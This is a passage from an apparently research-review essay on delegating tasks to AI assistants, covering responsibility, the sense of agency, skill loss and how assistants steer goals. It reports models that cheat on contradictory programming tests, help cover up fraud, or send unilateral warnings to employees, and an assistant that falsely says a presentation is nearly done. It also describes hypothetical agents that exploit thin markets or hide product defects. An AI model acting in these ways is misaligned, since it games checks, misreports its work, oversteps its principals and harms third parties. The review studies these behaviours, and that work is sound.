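A helper's conscience also can't restrain a principal who is free to choose a helper without one. In another experiment by the same researchers, people picked a helper after seeing a record of its past die-roll reports. They preferred dishonest helpers, and were more likely to choose a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026) formally models how people choose which AI will act for them. In the model, a moral AI limits only the users who adopt it. The cheating taxpayer can look for a less scrupulous assistant, just as he could for an accountant, but switching assistants is probably quicker and avoids an awkward conversation.

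Delegation does not always make people behave worse. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (Fernández Domingos et al., 2022) found that people acted more for the common good when they delegated to artificial agents in a game where a group has to contribute enough to avoid a shared loss. In Köbis and colleagues' die-roll and tax studies, 74 per cent of people who had tried both kinds of helper said they would rather do the task themselves next time. The researchers suggest making this the default and avoiding interfaces that let people claim not to know how a machine will interpret their instructions.

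### Newer models

The models in these experiments are old. The GPT-4 version in the guardrail tests dates from 2023, and the other three models date from 2024. Nobody seems to have repeated the die-roll and tax studies with models released in 2026.

The closest recent test, *I must delete the evidence* (2026), ran each model ten times through a much more serious scenario, in which a chief executive orders an AI agent to help cover up fraud and violence. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5.2 always refused, and GPT-5.2 also tried to warn other employees in the building. Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek v3.2 each refused only once, and GLM 4.7 never did. Claude 3.5 Sonnet always refused, although it had gone along with nearly every request to cheat at dice. A model's refusal to hide a violent crime is therefore weak evidence that it would refuse to cheat on a tax return by a few hundred dollars.

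Some models also cheat when nobody has asked them to. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) gave models programming tasks that they could not complete honestly because one of the tests contradicted the instructions. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated in 240 attempts, and reported the contradiction in 238 of them. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 103 of 120 attempts, even though it had rejected the shortcut in all 200 dilemmas when the researchers only asked what it would do. In Bandura's terms, the model could state a standard that did not govern its conduct, so a user can't rely on an honest instruction to produce an honest result.

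These differences between models may not last. *Criminal Career Patterns in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compared rule-breaking across 44 model versions and found large differences between makers and sharp changes in recent releases. An update may therefore change how readily an assistant cheats, even if its user's instructions stay the same.

A model that reliably refuses may still lack the judgement that makes a human proxy's conscience useful. *Blind Refusal* (2026) found that language models refuse to help users evade rules that are unjust, absurd or imposed without legitimate authority. It also examined whether models evaluate if a rule deserves to be obeyed or just assume that it does. A good accountant who would never hide a client's income might still help her get round a pointless filing requirement, because he can see that nobody would be worse off.

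## Whether people feel that delegated actions are their own

A person can blame herself for a lie only if she connects it with herself. Suppose an assistant selling a bicycle for its owner tells a buyer that the cracked frame is sound. The owner may read the message and feel that it has nothing to do with her, or it may sound so much like her that she doesn't notice the lie. Either reaction could keep her from correcting it. Psychologists have studied the feeling of distance in simple laboratory tasks, but the feeling that an assistant's actions are one's own has so far been explored mostly in theory.

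### Causing, feeling and judging

The sense of agency is the experience of controlling one's actions and, through them, events in the outside world. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science distinguishes this experience from the facts about who did what, and from a person's judgement about those facts. A woman who flicks a switch causes the light to come on, feels that she did, and would say so if asked. Because the three usually match, people rarely notice the difference.

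A person can judge that an action was her own without having felt that she was doing it. Suppose an AI assistant sells a woman's bicycle overnight on her instruction. She was asleep when the deal closed, so she had no feeling of making the sale. In the morning she might say "I sold my bicycle" or "it sold my bicycle", depending on whom she judges to have made the sale.

On one widely held account, the brain predicts what will follow when it sends a command to the muscles, and a person feels that she did something if what she senses matches that prediction. This explains the feeling well when she flips a light switch. When she types an instruction to an assistant, however, she can predict how the keys will feel but not what the assistant will later write to a buyer. People also work out afterwards what they have done, using the same reasoning they apply to any other event, so a user could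 lack the feeling and still judge correctly that she caused the outcome.

### Intentional binding

Asking people "Did you do that?" is an awkward way to study whether they feel an action is their own. The question sounds odd when nobody else could have done it, and people may answer as they think they should. Researchers therefore often use an indirect measure called intentional binding, the tendency to perceive a voluntary act and its effect as closer together in time than they are.

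In the original experiment, published in 2002, participants watched a rotating clock hand and pressed a key, which caused a tone 250 milliseconds later. They then reported where the hand had been at the press or at the tone. They placed the press slightly later and the tone slightly earlier than in trials with only a press or only a tone. This compression of the interval disappeared when their movement was passive. Later studies often use a quicker method, asking people to estimate the interval.

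Psychologists disagree about whether binding, in which an action and a resulting tone seem closer together in time than they are, measures the sense of agency. *On the Role of Interoception in Body and Object Perception* points to recent studies that found comparable binding without any intended action, and argues that people are inferring a cause. When a magnetic pulse to the brain makes a finger move, the movement and the tone seem further apart than they are. The absence of intention would explain why binding disappears, but not why it reverses. According to *Evaluating the Bayesian causal inference model of intentional binding through computational modeling*, binding also disappeared when people came to believe that the two events were not causally connected. *Temporal binding as multisensory integration* (Klaffehn, Sellmann and colleagues, 2021) treats binding as an example of the brain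 merging related signals, as it does when a ventriloquist's voice seems to come from the dummy.

The encyclopedia entry, written by Patrick Haggard, who led the original experiment, cites a meta-analysis in favour of the older view. People showed binding for actions they watched someone else perform, but significantly less than for their own, so acting oneself apparently increases binding. Binding probably reflects how closely an event seems tied to an action, which is related to feeling responsible for the event but is not the same.

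### Giving orders to another person

In *Action and perception in social contexts*, Pfister, Obhi and colleagues (2014) tested whether binding extends to what someone else does on command. Participants worked in pairs. The leader pressed a key, which caused a tone that signalled the follower to press another key. Leaders estimated both intervals as shorter than followers did, so they showed some binding for the follower's action. In a second experiment, the follower's key press caused a tone of its own. Leaders' estimates of the interval before this final tone were no shorter than followers'.

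Pfister and colleagues suggested that leaders knew the follower had caused the last tone, but they could not rule out two other explanations. The last tone came later, with other events between it and the leader's press, and the leaders had little to decide because they chose only when to start.

Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard (2018), in *Only giving orders?*, gave the person in command a real choice. Three women took turns as commander, agent and victim. The agent pressed one of two keys. One key gave the victim a painful electric shock and earned five cents, and the other did neither. A tone followed either key press. In some rounds the agent chose the key, and in others the commander told her which one to press.

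When participants chose and pressed a key themselves, they estimated the delay between the key press and the tone at 437 milliseconds on average, compared with 477 when they ordered someone else to press it. Their estimate was 475 when they only watched an agent who was free to choose, so giving the order seems to have made no difference to the estimate. Yet as commanders they rated their responsibility at 81.5 per cent, not significantly different from the 89 per cent they gave when they acted freely themselves.

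Caspar and colleagues suspect that commanders claimed responsibility because they knew they should. But the ratings also matched how much control the commanders had quite closely. In a second experiment, commanders rated their responsibility at 90 per cent when the agent had to obey, 64 per cent when the computer passed on a random order, and 42 per cent when the agent could ignore them. People who only wanted to look good would not need to vary their ratings this much. It seems more likely that the commanders based their ratings on how much control they thought they had had, whatever they felt at the time.

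Weaker binding did not reliably go with worse behaviour either. In the first experiment, participants chose slightly more shocks as commanders than as free agents (about 32 versus 29 in 60 rounds), but in the second they chose fewer (31 versus 36). Caspar and colleagues think the second result may have arisen because victims could no longer tell whose decision it was, which let agents hide behind their commanders.

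### Giving orders to a computer

*Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* (Didion, Garaialde and Coyle, 2026) reports two online experiments that replaced the human follower with a computer. In Study 1, a participant pressed a key and heard a beep. A synthetic voice then said "up", "down", "left" or "right", and a square on the screen moved in that direction. In half of the rounds the participant chose the direction with an arrow key, and in the rest she pressed the space bar and the computer chose at random. After each round she estimated one of the three intervals.

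The 35 people in the analysis underestimated the interval between their key press and the beep, which is the usual binding effect. They estimated the interval between the beep and the voice about correctly, and overestimated the one between the voice and the movement. Choosing the direction did not affect any of these estimates.

Didion and colleagues thought the task had two weaknesses: people rarely have to wait for a beep before a computer responds to them, and participants had no reason to care where the square went. Study 2, with 47 people in the analysis, removed the beep and replaced the square with a ghost in a simple game. The ghost moved left or right and gained or lost ten points. Participants again either chose the direction or left it to chance. This time they also rated, from 0 to 4, how far they had caused the ghost to move.

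Participants underestimated the interval between their key press and the computer's voice by about 42 milliseconds, after an adjustment for the length of the interval. They overestimated the interval between the voice and the movement by about 31 milliseconds, but this overestimate was not quite statistically significant. So they showed binding for the computer's first response but not for the final outcome. As before, it made no difference whether they had chosen the direction.

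Choosing made a large difference to participants' judgements. They mostly said that they had caused the ghost's movement when they had picked the direction and gained points, but mostly said that they had not when the computer had picked it, even if they gained points. Participants who could choose went for the points in 99 per cent of rounds, so there were too few chosen losses to analyse whether people would also say that they had caused a loss they chose. This is worth testing because *It's Not My Fault* found that binding is weaker when an action loses money.

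Didion and colleagues conclude that designers who want users to take responsibility cannot rely on instinct and should build in moments that make people stop and think. Before accepting an offer, for example, an assistant might ask the bicycle's owner whether she is happy with what it has told the buyer about the frame.

The evidence that people had no feeling of agency over the outcome is weaker than this advice implies. In Study 2, the second interval ran from the computer's voice to the ghost's movement, so the participant acted at neither end. A better test would have her estimate the whole interval, from her key press to the movement. In Caspar and colleagues' second experiment, commanders did estimate the delay between their own key press and the tone. Their estimates were no shorter when the agent had to obey them than when she could ignore them. But nobody judged a similar delay after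 acting alone, so the experiment does not show how much binding people lose by delegating.

A further difficulty is that Didion and colleagues used regression to remove the effect of interval length and analysed the error that remained. These remaining errors average about zero across all the estimates, so underestimating one interval tends to make another look overestimated. The difference between the two intervals is therefore more reliable than the claim that one of them showed no binding. However, the researchers report that the unadjusted errors in Study 1 followed a similar pattern.

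The finding about judgement is more robust and matters more for AI assistants. These experiments used a short script with a synthetic voice, not a language model. The script responded within a second to a single key press, whereas an assistant may take days to sell a bicycle. In *The experience of agency in human-computer interactions*, a review of earlier research, Limerick, Coyle and Moore (2014) cautioned that binding may not suit tasks on much longer timescales. It is hard to see what compression would mean for an owner who gives an instruction on Monday and learns of the sale on Thursday, but researchers could still ask her whether she sold the bicycle.

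Her answer may depend on how much she specified. An owner who set a minimum price and told the assistant to mention the crack resembles the participants who picked a direction. One who said "get rid of things I don't use" is only a little like those who pressed the space bar, because an assistant does not choose what to sell at random.

### How much the computer helps

Many people share a task with a computer instead of handing all of it over. Didion and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Coyle's group in which a computer helped people hit targets on a screen by pulling the mouse pointer towards the targets. Binding was as strong with mild help as with no help. Stronger help reduced it, even though it got people to their goals.

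*Automation Technology and Sense of Control* (Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues, 2012) studied a task closer to supervision. Thirteen people monitored a simulated aircraft and changed its heading when another aircraft got in the way. At the lowest level of automation, the participant decided on a new heading, set it with a wheel and pressed a button to carry it out. As the level rose, the autopilot took over first the decision, then the setting as well, and finally the button press.

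With each increase in automation, people estimated the delay between the command and its result as longer, and gave themselves less credit for avoiding the collision. They pressed the same button at three of the four levels, so inaction alone cannot explain their weaker sense of agency. Part of that sense seems to come from making the decision. If so, people may feel less agency when an assistant does all the planning and leaves them only to click "approve". However, the sample was small, and automation did not affect estimates at the shortest delay, three-quarters of a second.

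Help can also make people feel more in control. In *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency*, Ueda, Nakashima and Kumada (2021) had 60 people use a joystick to keep a cursor in the middle of a moving bar. The participants were not told that a computer corrected part of each error. They felt more in control when it removed a third of the error than when it removed none. The feeling levelled off with further help and began to decline when the computer removed more than 90 per cent of the error. When the computer did everything and ignored the joystick, people felt less in control than with no help.

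In Berberian's experiment the autopilot made the choice, while in Ueda's the person kept the aim and the computer carried it out better than she could. Ueda's participants also had to keep the joystick moving, so they always had something to take credit for. An assistant that knows its user well might combine these roles by making choices for her that she would have made herself.

### The moral shield hypothesis

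*The Proxy Agency Moral Shield*, an anonymous draft from 2026, predicts that users can come to feel that a well-personalised assistant is part of themselves, rather than feel distant from it, and may then fail to recognise its misconduct as something to stop.

The draft's main example is an investor whose trading agent has learned from three years of her transactions. Its trades look like hers, and she overrides none of them. As competition increases, the agent begins to exploit thinly traded securities at the expense of less-informed investors. She never asked for this, but she can see the trades, and they look to her like her own strategy working well.

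In the draft's reasoning, a personalised AI learns from a user's history until it reliably does what she would have done. She then recognises its choices with very little effort, which the draft calls semantic fluency. The draft bases this step on an experiment by Chambon and Haggard (2012), in which people felt more in control when a cue had made an action easier to select, even though they moved no better. If ease of selection is enough, a user could feel that she is the author of actions she neither planned nor carried out.

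The moral part of the argument depends on when people examine their conduct. A driver knows she is driving, but she does not weigh the ethics of every lane change unless something seems wrong. According to the draft, an action that feels like one's own has to go further wrong before people examine it. The assistant can therefore drift into harmful tactics for some time before its user steps in.

The draft uses the extended mind thesis, which the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers proposed in 1998, to explain how an assistant could feel like part of a person. They argued that a mind can include things outside the head. In their example, a man with a failing memory writes what he learns in a notebook and looks it up when he needs it. Clark and Chalmers concluded that the notebook is part of his mind because he always has it with him, trusts its contents without checking, and uses it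 as others use memory.

The draft adapts these conditions to an assistant that acts. The assistant must know the user well enough to match her intentions. She must accept its actions without much deliberation but remain able to reject them, and the actions must seem to her like things she would have done. The draft concedes that the original thesis concerned thinking and does not prove that a person's will or responsibility can extend in the same way. It claims only that users may experience the assistant as an extension of themselves. This restriction is sensible because a notebook holds what its owner wrote and does nothing by itself, whereas a trading agent can adopt a tactic its user has never considered.

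### How the shield differs from moral disengagement

Moral disengagement, as Bandura described it, requires a moral concern that has at least begun to form. For example, a seller half-notices that the assistant lied about the frame, and excuses the lie by telling herself that the assistant wrote it. Under the moral shield, she sees a confident description in her own style and moves on without recognizing a lie that needs excusing.

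The difference would matter for design. If people disengage, showing them the harm should help, because harm is harder to excuse when they can see it. If the shield exists, a user may read a complete record of her assistant's actions and see nothing wrong. According to the draft, vivid or serious harm should overcome either one. The draft also includes the caveat that some researchers think disengagement can happen before people are aware of it, which makes it hard to distinguish from the shield.

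The two accounts also make different predictions about whether people feel that an act is their own. Someone who pushes responsibility onto the assistant should feel that the act was less her own. On the shield account, she should feel that it was hers, and that feeling should make her slow to intervene. The draft does not treat this as an excuse. A user who feels that the act is her own may be fully responsible for what the assistant does, but less likely to act on that responsibility in time.

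One objection to the hypothesis is that an honest user's assistant stops acting as she would when it starts to cheat, so her feeling that its actions fit her should weaken just when she needs it to. The draft's reply is that most of what the assistant does still fits, which hides the part that doesn't. That is plausible for a gradual change in trading tactics, but less so for a plain lie to a buyer, which an honest seller might find jarring however well the rest of the message imitates her.

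### What the draft predicts

The draft turns the hypothesis into three predictions and says what would count against each.

| Prediction | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|
| With a personalised assistant, felt authorship holds up or rises at middle levels of automation, then levels off or falls. With a generic one, it falls steadily. | Personalisation makes no difference to the pattern |
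| While users feel strong authorship, a personalised assistant can become more aggressive before they step in. | Users step in as soon as the aggression begins, or their felt authorship has already fallen by then |
| Changing what the assistant has learned reduces aggression at less cost to felt authorship than warnings or blocked actions do. | Blocking harmful actions works just as well and costs no more |

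For the last prediction, the draft suggests training an AI to represent harming someone and being harmed as similar situations, so that it learns to avoid both. Users would not have to notice the harm themselves, but auditors would need to be able to inspect the change.

The moral shield is an untested proposal from a draft that reports no data. Ueda's results come closest to the predicted rise and fall in felt authorship, but the computer in that study had only the target's location and no information about the person holding the joystick. The die-roll experiments on cheating through a machine did not personalise the machine or measure the sense of agency. An assistant can also fit someone's tastes without fitting her intentions, as the duplicate snowboard in Anthropic's market showed.

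### An experiment to decide between distance and fusion

The draft proposes a game to test these accounts against each other. Players would draw on a shared resource with either a generic or a personalised AI, at four levels of automation. The game would measure how much players feel that they and the AI each contributed, and how often they override the AI. A difference in overrides alone would be ambiguous, since people may trust a personalised assistant more and so watch it less closely.

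A marketplace would make the test more precise. Each participant would first sell a dozen second-hand goods by chat, some with small defects. This would show how she writes, what prices she accepts and whether she tells buyers about defects. An assistant would then sell more goods for her. A random half of the participants would get an assistant trained on their own messages, and the rest would get one trained on a stranger's. No participant would know which kind she had, and scripted offers would ensure that both kinds did equally well at first.

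Every message would appear on the participant's screen for ten seconds before the assistant sent it, so that she could stop or change it. After several honest sales, the assistant would begin to hide defects, first trivial ones and then serious ones. The buyers would be other participants who could lose money, and the researchers would refund any losses afterwards. The assistant would also make some mistakes that hurt only the seller, such as accepting a poor offer.

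After each sale, the participant would rate separately how much it was her own doing and how much it was the assistant's. The researchers would count the lies she let through. At the end, they would pay her for correctly identifying which messages had been false, since people might otherwise pretend not to have noticed. The main comparison would include only participants who had been honest in their own sales, because someone who hides defects herself has no reason to object when her assistant does.

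If distance is the problem, participants should feel less ownership of the assistant's sales than of those they made themselves, and those who feel the least ownership should let the most lies through. Personalisation should then help, or at least do no harm. If fusion is the problem, participants with a personalised assistant should claim more of each sale as their own and also let more lies through. They should be no worse at catching mistakes that cost them money, because missing those too would mean they were just paying less attention.

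The paid test at the end would help distinguish fusion from moral disengagement. Sellers who can identify the false messages they let through probably excused them, while those who can't may never have seen them as false. A personalised assistant might also make lies easier to catch, because an honest seller might stop the first false sentence on seeing something she would never have written. If so, the moral shield hypothesis would be wrong.

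## What delegation does to skill and confidence

A seller can stop a false message about her bicycle only if she knows enough about bicycles to spot it. She may have learned this by selling a few herself. If an assistant handles every sale, she gets no more practice and may gradually lose the ability to sell without one. Bandura thought using a proxy could help people develop or hold them back. His account of self-efficacy, the belief that one can produce the results one wants, explains how both can happen.

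In Bandura's theory, this belief has four main sources, which McAuley, Mailey and colleagues list in their work on physical activity. People gain confidence when they succeed at something themselves, which Bandura called a mastery experience. They also gain it by watching others succeed, by hearing encouragement, and by interpreting their own bodily and emotional state, as when a speaker takes her steady pulse as a sign that she is ready. Bandura considered mastery the most powerful source. *Increased self-efficacy*, a study of nursing-home residents with dementia who did high-intensity exercise, uses this idea to explain why the residents felt proud and more confident afterwards.

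Whether a proxy helps or hinders someone depends on what the proxy leaves her to do and on how she uses the time she saves. A driving instructor who hands over the wheel gives her pupil a mastery experience. A chauffeur takes his passenger to her destination without giving her that experience, so she gets no better at driving, but she may spend the journey preparing for a court case and become a better lawyer.

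### Reliance on fitness instructors

Psychologists studied this question in exercise classes long before AI assistants existed. They measured both self-efficacy, a person's confidence in herself, and proxy efficacy, her confidence in her helper. *An Exploratory Investigation of the Relationship between Proxy Efficacy, Self-efficacy and Exercise* (Bray, Gyurcsik and colleagues, 2001) surveyed 127 women in the third week of a ten-week fitness programme about their confidence in themselves and in their instructor's ability to communicate, teach and motivate. It then tracked their attendance for four weeks. Women with more confidence in the instructor tended to have more confidence in themselves. Among the 33 beginners, the two beliefs together explained 34 per cent of the variation in attendance, with proxy efficacy alone accounting for 12 of those percentage points.

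Attendance shows only that people keep exercising while they have an instructor. Shields (2005), in *The Dilemma of Proxy-Agency in Exercise*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Waterloo, looked at what happens without one. People who preferred regular contact with an instructor were less confident than others about exercising, even within the class, and about coping if the class was suddenly cancelled. They also found it harder to exercise independently. When faced with losing their class, they were less likely to choose an activity they would manage themselves, and they were less satisfied with whatever they did instead.

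People who preferred to rely on an instructor felt less able to exercise alone. But Shields also found that they had less experience of exercising alone, and people who doubt themselves may seek out instructors in the first place, so the thesis can't show that the instructor weakened anyone's confidence.

Research on heart patients gives slightly better evidence of cause and effect, because these patients eventually have to leave a supervised programme and exercise at home. Bray, Brawley and Millen (2006), in *Relationship of Proxy Efficacy and Reliance to Home-Based Physical Activity*, studied 44 of them. Those who relied heavily on staff were less confident about exercising on their own, even after the researchers controlled for their confidence earlier in the programme. But patients who believed that the staff could help them learn to manage their own exercise exercised more often at home.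 *Too much of a good thing?*, a four-month study of 95 heart patients, likewise found that those who relied on staff were less confident and less persistent after the programme ended.

Trusting a helper is therefore different from relying on one, and it can go with greater independence if the helper teaches well. The helper's behaviour also seems to affect confidence. In an experiment by Bray, Saville and Brawley, heart patients who imagined working with a supportive member of staff reported more confidence in themselves, including for exercise they would organise alone, than those who imagined a neutral one.

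These studies are small, and most are observational. They may also underestimate what people can lose by relying on an AI assistant. A fitness instructor can plan the session and motivate the class, but she can't do anyone's press-ups, so even the most dependent member still practises the exercises and mainly misses out on learning to plan and motivate herself. An assistant can write the whole report or handle the entire sale of the bicycle, so its user practises only giving instructions.

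### Programmers tested without AI

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested what people learn when an AI can do the whole task. Their 52 participants regularly used the programming language Python but had never used Trio, a library of ready-made code for programs that do several things at once. Anthropic, where Tamkin works, describes them as mostly junior engineers, although more than half had been coding for at least seven years.

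Participants had up to 35 minutes to complete two short tasks with the Trio library, using instructions and web search. A randomly chosen half could also consult an assistant running on GPT-4o, which could see their code and write a complete, correct solution. All participants then took a quiz without AI, in which they had to find errors, read code and explain the ideas behind the library.

The group with AI scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, a fairly large difference of about three-quarters of a standard deviation (d = 0.74, p = 0.01). Shen and Tamkin report it as 17 per cent, though 4.15 out of 27 is closer to 15. The AI group was not significantly faster on average, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes on questions to the assistant. But everyone in the AI group finished the second task, while four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time.

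The biggest gap was in finding errors, which is what someone supervising an AI's code most needs to do. The typical participant without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one for the typical participant with AI. Some were mistyped names, but fixing others required understanding how Trio works. Shen and Tamkin think resolving errors without help taught people the most. That fits Bandura's view of mastery, although the quiz measured skill and not confidence.

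They watched the screen recordings and sorted most of the AI group by how each person had used the assistant.

| Use of the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
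| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Kept asking it to fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

The twelve people who asked for explanations or about concepts averaged about 69 per cent, roughly the same as the group without AI. The four who kept asking the assistant to fix their code did worst, even though they took the longest. People who typed out the AI's code by hand scored about the same as those who pasted it in.

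These groups are tiny, and people chose for themselves how to use the assistant. The better programmers may have asked better questions. Researchers would have to randomly assign people to ask for explanations to find out whether doing so preserves learning. The experiment also lasted about an hour and tested people straight afterwards, so it provides little evidence of what they would have known a month later. Shen and Tamkin expect the loss to be greater with AI agents, which need even less from the user than a chatbot does.

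The researchers had trouble finding people who would do the tasks without AI. In the first pilot study, 35 per cent of those who were supposed to work unaided used it anyway. After stricter warnings, about a quarter still did.

Other research has found that help from AI can improve people's work without making them better at it. According to Shen and Tamkin, Wu and colleagues found that people did better on writing tasks, such as a performance review, when they used AI, but the improvement disappeared when they next worked alone. Wiles and colleagues found the same with consultants who used AI for data science, and compared the AI to an exoskeleton.

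In *When the Scaffold Stays On*, Yao (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for practising competitive programming, over a much longer period, from 2018 to 2025. The site does not enforce any limit on AI, so two users can submit equally good work even if only one of them could have done it alone. Yao checked which users appeared in two major competitions that ban AI and supervise entrants in person. The patterns were consistent with the qualifying rounds admitting people who used AI alongside practice and keeping out those who used it instead of practising. This is observational evidence from an unusually dedicated group, but it suggests that people can use AI and still become very good at something.

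### Feeling capable with an assistant

Someone who has sold a dozen things through an assistant may feel sure that she can sell anything, and she may be right as long as the assistant works. Her confidence combines self-efficacy with proxy efficacy. If a researcher asks, "How confident are you that you can sell a bicycle online?", she may report high confidence because of either one. To separate the two, the researcher would have to ask about selling with the assistant and then without it, much as Shields asked about the cancelled class.

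Interviews with AI users show how strong the combined feeling can be. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (Beacock, Xu and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews and video diaries from 51 people, nearly all of them daily chatbot users (18 in the United States, 19 in Singapore and 14 in Germany). Between April and July 2025, participants recorded their AI use in the diaries and gave interviews of about two hours at home or at work. Google funded the study and employs several of the researchers.

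Participants most often reported a greater ability to shape their lives. This is broader than the sense of agency that psychologists measure with key presses and tones, which concerns control over a particular action. A flight attendant said AI had helped her become a DJ. A woman in Singapore credited it with her higher pay, because she now wrote better emails and men at work took her more seriously. Some thought AI simply freed up their time, and one used that time to take two-hour lunches with her colleagues.

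Participants rarely used AI less after it failed them. Rhonda (a pseudonym), a business owner, asked a chatbot to build a presentation for investors. It repeatedly told her that the work was nearly done, then failed ten hours before the meeting, and she had to make the presentation herself. She kept using it because she felt AI had taken her from 60 per cent of her potential to more than 80 per cent. Beacock and colleagues conclude that such perceived gains explain people's use of AI better than trust does.

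The study can't establish this firmly because it recruited people who were still using AI every day. Anyone who gave up on AI after a failed presentation would probably not have qualified. The study also didn't test what participants could do without AI, and the researchers acknowledge that some of the gains may be illusory. Many participants worried about this too. One of them, Travis, enjoyed being better at data analysis, but when he caught himself wanting to ask a chatbot for a simple sum, he told himself he was "getting dumb".

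People whose lives were less stable tended to report larger gains and to use AI for more sensitive matters. If their confidence depends on the assistant, they may also lose the most when it fails or the company changes it. Participants with little confidence in their own judgement tended to treat the chatbot's performance as a reflection on themselves. One woman kept revising her work emails with ChatGPT and then blamed herself for wasting time, since she assumed it would always write better than she could. Using it seems to have reminded her of her shortcomings. Two steadier participants, a teacher and a young man in the semiconductor industry, found AI useful for particular jobs but did not feel that it had changed what they were capable of.

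People don't always mistake the assistant's ability for their own. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, the programmers with AI rated their own learning lower than the others did, and they had in fact learned less. Several said afterwards that they wished they had paid more attention to how Trio worked. People probably notice gaps in their knowledge more easily just before a quiz than after a year of constant access to an assistant.

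### When keeping control has a cost

*Sustaining Human Agency, Attending to Its Cost* tested whether it is safest for people to keep as much of the work as they can. In each of 45 pairs, a recent Chinese immigrant to the United States asked a native English speaker for advice about housing. They exchanged text messages for half an hour, and software translated the immigrant's messages from Mandarin.

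Some of the immigrants could only mark each translation with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, which their partner could see. Others could edit the English before sending it, either unaided or with two alternative wordings from a language model. Those who could edit felt much more in control of what they said, rating their agency at 5.95 out of 7 without the suggestions and 6.13 with them, compared with 4.34 for those who only marked the translations. Their partners noticed no significant difference.

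Pairs covered more topics when the immigrant could edit the translations, but the immigrant added less detail to each one. Immigrants who could only mark the translations with the thumbs added an average of 3.76 further messages per topic, compared with 2.89 for those who could edit without suggestions and 2.50 for those who could edit with them. The pairs with editing also understood each other less well. At the end, both partners ranked five considerations, such as cost and nearby services, by how much they mattered to the immigrant's family. On a scale from 0 to 1, their rankings agreed at 0.57 when the immigrant could only mark the translations, and at 0.34 and 0.33 in the two editing conditions.

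The researchers suggest that editing in a language the immigrants had not mastered distracted them from the conversation. This is plausible, though participants in all three groups found the task equally demanding. The thumbs may also have helped directly by showing partners which sentences to distrust. Either way, the people who felt most in control did not get the best result. Editing might have improved their English over time, which would be a reason to accept a worse conversation now, but the researchers did not test this. They recommend encouraging people to edit only where a misunderstanding would be costly.

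### Agentivism's conditions for learning

*Agentivism* is a learning theory about when delegated work leaves people more capable. It defines learning as lasting growth in ability and sets out four conditions for it.

Learners must first delegate selectively, so that they still frame the problem and decide what would count as a good answer. They must then check the AI's output against evidence and the needs of the task. Next, they must rework it until they can explain why it is right, say when it would fail and adapt it to a new case. The theory calls this step reconstructive internalisation. Finally, they must be able to use what they have learned with less help or none.

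A student who asks an AI to prove a theorem could meet these conditions by deciding beforehand which steps she needs to understand, checking each line, and then writing out the proof in her own words without looking at the AI's version. A week later, she would try a similar theorem alone. If she only reads the AI's proof, she has an answer to hand in and may well feel that she understands it.

The fourth condition is a test of whether learning has happened, not a cause of it. Because the theory includes this test in its definition of learning, part of its central claim is true by definition. Researchers can check the claims that involve the first three conditions. *Agentivism* predicts, for example, that people who substantially rework an AI's output will remember more than those who lightly edit it, and that making people justify their use of AI advice will help them later even if they find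 it a nuisance. It also predicts that people who keep delegating without reworking the results will become worse at judging their own competence.

Shen and Tamkin's results fit the theory fairly well. The two people who got the highest scores had delegated writing the code but then questioned the assistant until they understood the code. The four who kept asking the assistant to check their code were delegating the checking, which *Agentivism* describes as part of learning. But *Agentivism* reports no new data, and a dozen or so programmers are weak evidence for the theory.

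Meeting the conditions also takes time. The two high scorers needed 24 minutes, while the four who delegated everything needed 19.5. At work, where a manager may see only the finished code, an employee has little incentive to spend the extra minutes. Because a finished essay no longer shows what its writer knows, *Agentivism* recommends that teachers assess how students used the AI and what they can later do with less help.

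### Skills people may not need

One reply to worries about losing skills is that people have always let skills go and are usually better off for it. On this view, someone who has forgotten how to fill in a tax return may not have lost anything she should miss. Bandura would have had some sympathy with this, since he saw control as a burden as well as a benefit.

She may also have gained something, and gains should be counted along with lost skills. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, 2026) reports a survey of 331 software developers at Microsoft, in which 45 per cent described doing familiar work faster and 36.9 per cent described doing work that had previously been beyond them. Some said they had learned new skills with AI. These are self-reports, and doing work with AI that was once beyond them does not show that they could now do it alone.

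Shen and Tamkin's quiz tested the skills that people need to supervise an AI. They left out writing code, because an AI query or a web search can easily correct a mistake in syntax.

The experiment suggests that it is difficult to give up doing a task and keep the ability to judge it, at least for someone new to the task, because the participants without AI seem to have learned to find errors by making them. Participants with AI scored lower on average than those without it at every level of general coding experience. An accountant who has prepared tax returns for twenty years can probably hand them to an assistant and still spot a strange deduction, at least for a while, but a trainee who has never prepared one may not notice it.

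How much a lost skill matters also depends on what happens when the help stops. Someone who sells a bicycle once every ten years can accept a poor price if her assistant is unavailable. A heart patient who can't exercise without staff may stop exercising, and a programmer who can't find an error may have to leave a hospital's booking system broken until someone else finds it. People like the patient and the programmer have a good reason to practise without help now and then, even when they would do better with it.

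## How assistants and companions influence what users choose

An assistant may change what a person wants, so she can end up with a result she would not otherwise have chosen, even if she has kept all the skills she needs to sell a bicycle herself. Suppose she asks what her old bicycle is worth, and the assistant names a price, mentions that many people are switching to electric bicycles, shows her three models and offers to put the money from the sale towards one. By evening she wants an electric bicycle, and the assistant orders it. She exercised proxy agency, but that concept assumes that the goals are the principal's, and the assistant supplied part of this one.

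In *Agency in the Age of AI*, Swarup (2025) lists six ways an adversary could reduce a person's agency. The adversary could make her actions fail, disrupt her planning, steer her desires and goals, convince her that what she wants is unachievable, damage her ability to form true beliefs, or leave her with only bad options. Swarup bases the list on Bratman's planning theory and notes that the same things can happen without malice. An assistant could follow every instruction and still steer the goals behind them, so a user who checked only whether it had followed her instructions would find nothing wrong.

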